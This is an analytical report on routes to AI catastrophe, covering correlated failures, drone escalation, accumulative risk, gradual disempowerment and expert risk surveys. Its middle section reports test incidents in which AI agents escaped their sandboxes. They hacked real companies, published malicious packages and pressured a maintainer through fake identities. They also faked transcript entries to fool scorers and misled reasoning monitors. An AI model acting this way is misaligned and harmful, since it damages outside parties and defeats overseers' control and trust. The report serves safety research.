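In this report's opening example, neighbouring towns sent tankers of clean water to the poisoned city. They could not have done so if they had bought the same dosing software and received the same faulty update.

Suppose ten water companies each have a 1% chance of a serious dosing failure in a given week. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same week is about one in 41 million. If all ten run the same program and fail only when a bad update breaks every copy, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all ten fail together, no company can supply water to the others.

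Systems can fail together without coordinating. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, they may make correlated errors because they share a model, data, instructions or operating conditions. Safeguards can also fail together, so what they depend on matters more than how many there are. For example, if a backup control room and an emergency hotline both need the same phone network, a network outage could disable both.

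A shared fault also needs a shared trigger to cause failures everywhere at once. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened months apart because each required a separate faulty sensor reading. A software update or a sudden market change can reach every copy of an AI system on the same day.

Sharing a model has advantages too, since one correction can repair every copy. But if hospitals, banks and freight companies all rely on the same model, people may hesitate to switch it off for repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and technical ability to stop a system long after it has lost any workable alternative to it.

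### Catastrophes at each level of AI ability

Turchin and Denkenberger classified AI catastrophes by the system's ability and by whose actions cause them. They argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of ability.

| Level | The system's situation | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | May be superhuman in one domain, but depends on people | Infrastructure accident, malicious software, wrong command to a robot army |
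| Young AI | Slightly above human level and improving itself, but people or rivals could still stop it | System starts a disaster to escape or to block its rivals |
| Mature AI | Has taken over the world | Paperclip factory, misread human values, war between two AI systems |

A young AI is dangerous partly because it is weak and, like Sotala's desperate AIs, short of time, so it may choose cruder and more destructive methods than a superintelligence would need. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak after the first self-improving system appears and before one system, or a group of them, gains global power.

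They also list many global risks from narrow AI, some involving systems that already existed when they wrote in 2018. These risks include malicious software, accidental war between drone armies, and errors in nuclear warning systems. They suspect that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help little against such risks, since narrow systems depend mainly on people.

The list shows that such catastrophes are conceivable, but Turchin and Denkenberger don't think malicious software would cause extinction if it affected only one domain, such as cars or home electronics. It would have to disrupt several domains together or reach almost every computer. However, they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 50 million people would fall short of their standard but meet Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths.

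### Escalation between automated weapons

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry, defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that, once active, select and engage targets without human intervention.

 Two forces made up of such weapons could escalate a conflict that neither government wanted.

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with drones, and each has programmed its fleet to answer any approach with twice the force it detects. A faulty sensor reports an intruder that isn't there, so one fleet sends two drones. The other fleet detects them and sends four. If each response takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes after five minutes and involves more than a thousand drones. Both fleets have operated as programmed, and a commander who needs ten minutes to work out what is happening would be too late to prevent this escalation.

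*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of stories about how AI might kill everyone, contains a much larger version in which national leaders write "red lines" directly into their drones' instructions to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers a response that crosses another red line, and the responses escalate into a world war that kills almost all humans.

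The clash would become a global catastrophe only if several conditions held. Both sides would have to let machines respond without human approval, under rules that call for stronger responses instead of equal ones, and with no mechanism to force a pause. The fighting would also have to spread beyond the strait, through alliances or attacks on other bases, and escalate to weapons that can kill on a global scale. Removing any one of these conditions might keep the clash local.

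Financial markets provide a real example of the feedback. On 6 May 2010, a very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, caused US share prices to plunge. The crash erased almost $1 trillion of market value, but prices rebounded in less than half an hour, as Chin recounts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares autonomous weapons with these algorithms and warns that violence could escalate before humans can intervene. The comparison is fair on speed, but deaths and sunken ships could not be reversed as the fall in prices was.

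Researchers have also put AI models in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every model threatened to use nuclear weapons. The models used them less often than they threatened to, although they were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

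These results give some support to the worry about accidents, because a player that goes to the brink and never backs down leaves little room for error. Still, a game is weak evidence about a real war, since nobody dies in a game and no government has given these models such authority.

Nuclear weapons already leave people very little time to decide. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a chain of decisions that planners have mostly made in advance, leaving a few minutes for the final one. They name computer errors as one of the main causes of past near misses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A faster automated system might have left nobody in a position to make that judgment.

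*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a military AI race could further shorten decision times and tempt governments to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several countries have given assurances that they won't do this, but the paper expresses doubt that every nuclear power will refrain. Requiring human approval for a launch is also a weak safeguard if the person has two minutes to decide and has learned to trust the AI.

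Governments have accepted some limits on other weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. US policy requires designs that allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the same work notes that an autonomous system may operate where communications have failed and may act faster than a commander can intervene.

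Competition creates pressure to loosen these limits. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI, to make drones and other weapons more autonomous. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), since updated to cover this, treats the drone war as an illustration of competitive pressure, not as proof of its theory. It also distinguishes drones that steer themselves to a target from drones that choose the target. An increase in self-steering does not show that armies have handed over the decision to kill.

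Turchin and Denkenberger think drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. That seems right. The most believable route from a drone clash to a global catastrophe involves frightened leaders with nuclear weapons making their own rushed decisions based on bad information.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An automated war could be over in hours, but other routes to catastrophe might take decades. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture of a superintelligence that suddenly destroys or cripples humanity the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

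| Premise about | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that cause local disruptions |
| The spread | It can reach every important part of society | Each disruption spreads through particular parts of society |
| The feedback | Every gain makes the next easier and resistance harder | Disruptions amplify one another and weaken society's ability to correct itself |
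| The end | A sudden catastrophe | A trigger brings down an already fragile society |

Climate change is similar in that no single car or power station does much harm, but their emissions add up. Kasirzadeh argues that people who study existential risk and people who study AI's social harms may be looking at different stages of the same process. Surveillance, fraud and unemployment are bad in themselves and may also make society less able to survive a later shock.

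She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people don't believe the emergency instructions. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional wars grow into larger ones.

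The story shows how distrust could turn a blackout into something worse. It is less useful as an example of a modest trigger bringing down a fragile society, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a stable society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies around the world. This answers only half of the objection, because Covid is good evidence that disruption can spread globally, but most of what it disrupted recovered.

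The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She models accumulative risk, which she also calls aggregative, on a financial crisis, which no single bank plans. For years before the crash, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system therefore seemed sturdy until it reached a tipping point, with few early failures to alarm regulators. After such a crisis, central banks began using stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says we need similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

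Her account also explains why caution is difficult. If 1,000 separate decisions to deploy AI each add a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, each risk looks negligible next to the benefits of that decision, but together they add up to a risk of about 1%. A rule against taking serious risks might permit each decision on its own even though it would forbid the whole series.

Vredenburgh treats nuclear war as a decisive risk because certain people have centralised control of the weapons and could start a war on purpose. Kasirzadeh's definition concerns suddenness and does not mention centralised control. The difference matters for the drones in the strait because their war would be as sudden as a decisive catastrophe but would come from interactions nobody intended, as a financial crisis does.

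### Several crises at once

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument that assumes less about a final trigger. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

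He assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has an insatiable goal like the paperclip machine's. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover story, so his argument does not depend on it.

The second claim carries most of the weight. Bales supports it by describing four ways in which AI could damage society's general ability to solve problems:

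- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the harm and lose interest in preventing it.
- Disinformation could make it hard to agree on what is wrong.

Any of these would make every other problem harder to handle. This argument is more convincing than one that depends on a chain of specific events, because it applies whichever emergency comes next. Bales says it is still only an argument for plausibility. He deliberately concentrates on cases that go badly, and he acknowledges that harms can also reduce one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents several other kinds of harm.

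From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting, extreme power. People could hand over most decisions to competing AI systems that pursue poor measures of success, such as economic output instead of well-being. Or an AI system could still take over, since a society in crisis may already have given it a great deal of power and may struggle to organise against it. A local failure could therefore make the global scenario easier to bring about, even if the failure itself never spread worldwide.

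### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path that does not require an emergency, a power-seeking AI system, or a conspiracy between systems. This path belongs to the last term in Sienicki and Sienicki's sum, which covers existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe.

Their argument begins with why society serves people as well as it does. Anyone with money in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee, because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. Consumers have money mainly because their work is useful to somebody. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People also influence society deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

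Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence if AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't. Wages would disappear, and so would the spending that directs the economy towards what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder to protect human jobs through either.

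Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable but control a shrinking share of resources. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 20%, they would be twice as rich but have little say in what the economy did. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities.

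In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice when they are losing out, and they organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries also differ. The European Union and China have their own institutions and rules, so a change that spreads quickly through the United States may be slower or take another form elsewhere. That is a problem for an argument that the catastrophe would be global and permanent.

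Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička also concedes that revolts like the Luddites' often had only a short-lived direct effect. But people have leverage if they resist while the economy still needs them, and a gradual process gives them years to use it.

Jedlička still expects serious conflict between people who depend on AI and people it makes worse off, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. If he is right, disempowerment that starts gradually is less likely to continue that way.

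### How well the evidence supports each step

Most failures never get far along this path. The 2010 crash reversed within half an hour, and regulators ordered the 737 MAX grounded. Computer viruses are even stronger evidence, because they have spread in huge numbers for decades and are almost impossible to eradicate, yet the internet has not collapsed. In Stix and colleagues' terms, they are highly persistent but not catastrophically severe. The 2017 WannaCry outbreak reached computers around the world and, according to Bales, cost Britain's health service £92 million, a serious loss but far short of a global catastrophe.

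An AI system that nobody can fully remove from the world's computers would not necessarily cause a disaster. But existing computer viruses are an imperfect comparison. Turchin and Denkenberger noted in 2018 that few computer systems could directly harm people, and they expected that to change as more machines went online. A virus that could adapt to its targets might also be harder to contain than existing ones.

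| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Well-documented accidents with automated systems | That one will hit a service on which much of the world depends |
| Propagation | Financial crises, Covid, models of linked networks | That an AI failure will spread through many essential services worldwide |
| Feedback | The 2010 crash | That the feedback will outlast attempts to stop it |
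| Loss of coordination | Partial breakdowns, such as overloaded hospitals | That many countries will lose the ability to respond together |
| Failed recovery | No modern global precedent | That the loss will be permanent |

The evidence for the early steps is much stronger than for the later ones. Covid spread worldwide without AI, and the 2010 flash crash involved fast feedback but stayed within the financial markets. Nobody has observed an AI failure that involved fast feedback and also spread worldwide.

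History also can't settle whether humanity would recover. People have rebuilt after wars, plagues and famines, which is a good reason to expect them to do so again. But this record is less reassuring than it looks, because no one would be left to record a disaster that humanity didn't survive.

Gradual disempowerment would have to be detected through different evidence, because it skips most of these steps. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American income going to workers has stayed close to 60% for over a century. Worldwide, labour's share fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, but most of that fall came too early for today's AI to have caused it. If labour's share fell steeply as companies adopted AI, and household spending fell too, that would be much stronger evidence that the process had begun.

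## When a general-purpose system causes local harm

General-purpose AI systems have already done harm that stayed local, though a failure that spreads worldwide is still hypothetical. In an early and fairly simple case, a coding agent deleted a company's database in 2025. In 2026, general-purpose models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of how well the models could hack.

Most of these tests were versions of an exercise called capture the flag. The tester invents a company, simulates its network and asks the model to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers want to measure the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that block hacking in the products sold to the public. They rely on the test environment, or on the model's own restraint, to keep the attack from reaching real people or organizations.

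### The attacks

The largest attack came from OpenAI's own tests. In July the company was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were stuck found flaws in a service that supplied them with software. They used the service to leave one another messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet.

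Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

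The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they reasoned that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They were looking for clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. However, OpenAI's agents kept going inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start stopping the runs.

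OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its test runs. It found three break-ins and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same partner company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

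- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the imaginary company it had to attack, but a real company had the same name. In four separate runs the model attacked the real one. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
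- An internal research model looked online for another target when it couldn't reach the intended one, and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

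In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff then noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

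| Case | Who lost control, and for how long | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, for about 11 days | Theft of credentials, internal data and code from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's defenders, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Anthropic and its partner, for one run | Malicious code on 15 systems, break-in at a security company | PyPI removed the package, and later the session timed out |
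| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | The same, for four runs | Theft and deletion of one company's data | Nobody noticed until July |
| Anthropic: research model | The same, for one run | Break-in at one company | The model stopped itself |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | The same, for one run | Break-ins at outside organisations | Nobody noticed until August |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, for up to three days | None found | A maintainer's refusal, then a security alert |

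Each of Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic could easily have stopped the model during that time, but it didn't know that anything was wrong. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a passive loss of control than an active one. OpenAI's case was more active, because its agents got around barriers that the company had put up to contain them. Neither case meets the 2026 international definition, because both were too easy to end.

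### What the developers blamed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation and they had apparently believed it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause. It thought it had been too quick to treat what a model wrote about its beliefs as evidence of what the model actually believed.

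Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet it had reached was real. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of output the model had seen, without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

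Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, meaning reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep trying even when somebody could get hurt. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did. It also maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been offline as intended.

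That last point doesn't apply to the other two organisations. AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose, since a human attacker would have the internet too. It blames its monitoring, which was not built to watch the tests live, and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

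OpenAI's test environment was meant to be sealed, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The company lists four faults in their behavior: cheating to get a better score, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It also admits leaving out protections it already used elsewhere. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

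People had also missed earlier signs. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents crashed the service they were misusing. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, though the people in charge had not understood what the message board was for. The agents had a new message board by the next day. Knight Capital made much the same mistake after its first trading error.

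### Replaying the British incident

AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The model had described its targets as "personas". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had also reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but still treated the developers as part of the test.

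If the model had only made a factual mistake, better evidence should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by returning the model to just before it submitted the malicious code. Models working on long tasks periodically write summaries of what they have done. The researchers edited the model's summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps while another program simulated responses from the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

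After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This worked in 22 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that people would normally put such an order in the instructions, so placing it in the summary may have made it easier to disregard.

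Anthropic got similar results when it replayed the PyPI case. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but had no significant effect on what it did. A line stating that it had reached the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of trials it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about the limits of the task quickly became less effective. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more steps since.

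Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found it in six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

In replays of this kind, the model really is in a simulation. A model that wrote "this is simulated" and attacked was correct, and nobody was in danger, so it is hard to say how often the same model would attack a real person. But this doesn't explain the gap very well, because a model that had recognized the simulation should also have said so when the researchers asked about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 usually told them that the harm would be real. The replay's starting point may matter more. The model had already planned the attack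 by then, and Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that a model tends to continue what it has been doing.

### Dangerous tendencies or faulty tests?

On one reading, the incidents show tendencies that would be dangerous in a more capable system. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot". The agents sought credentials, computer access and one another's help because these were useful for an unrelated goal, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money for the number. None of this shows a desire for power that outlasts the task, but the tasks lasted only a day or so, and Carlsmith's argument is about systems with much longer plans.

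The other reading is that the incidents came from faulty tests, which people found and stopped. The testers told models to hack, switched off the filters, gave some models impossible tasks and left a way out to the internet. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

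The two readings lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If the tendencies are the main problem | If the tests are the main problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with clear limits and a possible solution | Some models still go out of bounds | Attacks all but disappear | Clear limits helped a lot, but Mythos 5 ignored some of them |
| Ordinary work | Similar conduct on long, hard tasks | Hardly any | AISI has no clear indication of it outside tests, but METR has found related behavior inside AI companies |
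| Newer models | Fewer clumsy attempts, better hidden ones | Steady improvement | Lower attack rates, though the models may recognise the test |

METR's evidence comes from a report published in May 2026, before any of these incidents became public. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks. METR was assessing agents that AI companies use internally, so hacking exercises can't fully explain these cases. But the users were still AI companies, and we can't tell from any of these cases how often an office assistant misbehaves.

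Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. In the British replay, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it remarked more often that somebody might be testing its alignment. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative.

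The two readings are partly compatible. A faulty test can expose an existing tendency, and the replays are fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5 had one, because its behavior mostly stayed the same after its information was corrected. The second reading is more convincing about the remedies. An offline machine, a clear statement of what is off limits and a monitor that somebody is watching would have prevented most of this, and none of these requires solving the alignment problem. They might not be enough for a system that could escape as OpenAI's agents did and also had a goal of staying out.

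### Why the limited harm settles little

The damage was small compared with the trading losses and plane crashes that much simpler software has caused, but this doesn't help us decide between the readings. Under both, we would expect limited damage from the models of 2026, either because they were not yet capable enough to do worse (the first reading) or because they were never likely to (the second).

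Limited damage is only weak evidence about which reading is right, because both readings predict it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose somebody considers the two readings equally likely, and expects the damage to stay limited with 95% probability if the first is right and 99% if the second is. Learning that the damage was limited should lower their confidence in the first reading from 50% to 49%. A better experiment would give a model a solvable task and explicitly ban it from interfering with outsiders. If they expected an attack 30% of the time on the first reading and 3% on the second, a single attack would raise their confidence in the first to 91%.

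The amount of harm also depended on luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. If ordinary programmers had installed it, the same behavior by the model could have done much more harm. Luck may also explain why the research model stopped itself, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

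Severe harm would not have proved the first reading either. Knight's losses were enormous, but no one thinks its router had a dangerous tendency that would get worse if the router were more intelligent.

Finally, people can only count the attacks they know about. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first search missed the January case. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But it relied on Claude for the closer reading of the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and a model's biased reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated.

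OpenAI's agents went further and worked on falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The fakes were small trials, and in their reasoning the agents wrote only about deceiving the automated scorer. But investigators read the same transcripts, so a model that became good at faking entries would also be harder for people to catch.

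## How risk assessments rate the two scenarios

No AI takeover has happened, so figures for the global scenario come mostly from asking people what they expect, whereas investigators can count break-ins, even if they miss some. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, whose answers put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17%. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of any AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.35% or less. Much of the gap is because the two groups meant very different things by a catastrophe.

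### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and 4% worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The last round ended more than seven months before the break-ins of July 2026, so the results don't reflect those incidents.

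The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the main question. Experts estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years. They divided 100 points among the levels, so ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% probability.

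The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

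Four of the risks bear most directly on the global and local scenarios.

| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Systems with skills such as hacking, deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Systems that act against the goals of their designers or users | About 17% | 9% |
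| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures among several systems | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail under varying conditions | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges for the last two risks are inferred. Neither was among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, so their mitigated figures must lie between 5% and 10%. Neither had one of the largest reductions, which were 8 to 10 percentage points, so their business-as-usual figures should be no higher than about 18%.

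Misalignment is the closest match to the global scenario, and lack of robustness to the local one. But these ranges are too wide to show which of the two the experts considered more likely to end in catastrophe. Even the order of the top two is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%.

The table also leaves out most local accidents, because it counts only the worst of the five levels. Knight Capital's loss and each of the 737 MAX crashes would rate as "severe" on this scale, and the Uber crash as "substantial". One expert who commented on robustness thought substantial harm was the most likely result, but that catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components supported critical infrastructure or defence systems with no fallback.

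### An all-or-nothing risk

Saeri and colleagues also calculated an average severity for each risk, counting negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. Competitive dynamics, the danger that an AI race leads to unsafe systems, tied for first. Misalignment had about the same chance of catastrophe but ranked outside the top five. False information ranked fifth, although its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%.

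Two invented risks show how this can happen.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 15% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 17% | 3.07 |
| Risk B | 3% | 12% | 33% | 35% | 17% | 3.51 |

Both risks have a 17% chance of catastrophe, but Risk A is more likely to do little or no harm. The experts seem to have thought misalignment was more like Risk A. One explained that somebody who imagines a single superintelligence will expect it to be either aligned or catastrophic. This expert instead expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as higher profits or a stable power grid, and so predicted more failures, but smaller ones.

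A government would rank misalignment lower by average severity than by the chance of catastrophe. Neither ranking is wrong, but the choice between them matters most for risks like the global scenario, where the worst outcome is far worse than the typical one.

### What the mitigations assume

Mitigations cut the estimated chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 8 percentage points, or nearly half. They cut the estimate for dangerous capabilities by a similar proportion and the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for power centralisation, where AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands, fell less, from 18% to 11%. Several experts doubted that technical fixes could do much to prevent this concentration, because the companies that build AI benefit from it.

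These reductions do not measure the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that details would anchor people's answers, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary safety tests and another licences and inspections. The higher-rated risks also had further to fall, and the study can't separate the effect of their higher starting point from a belief that they are easier to fix.

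A smaller study from RAND, a US research organisation, addressed policy more directly. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts to identify the measures most likely to reduce the probability of AI catastrophes, including loss of human control.

### Why 17% is not the chance of a takeover

A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study even if nobody dies, because the experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Several countries losing power or a global loss of privacy would also count. On Stix and colleagues' scale, a $100 billion loss scores 75, in the lower half of the Bounded range.

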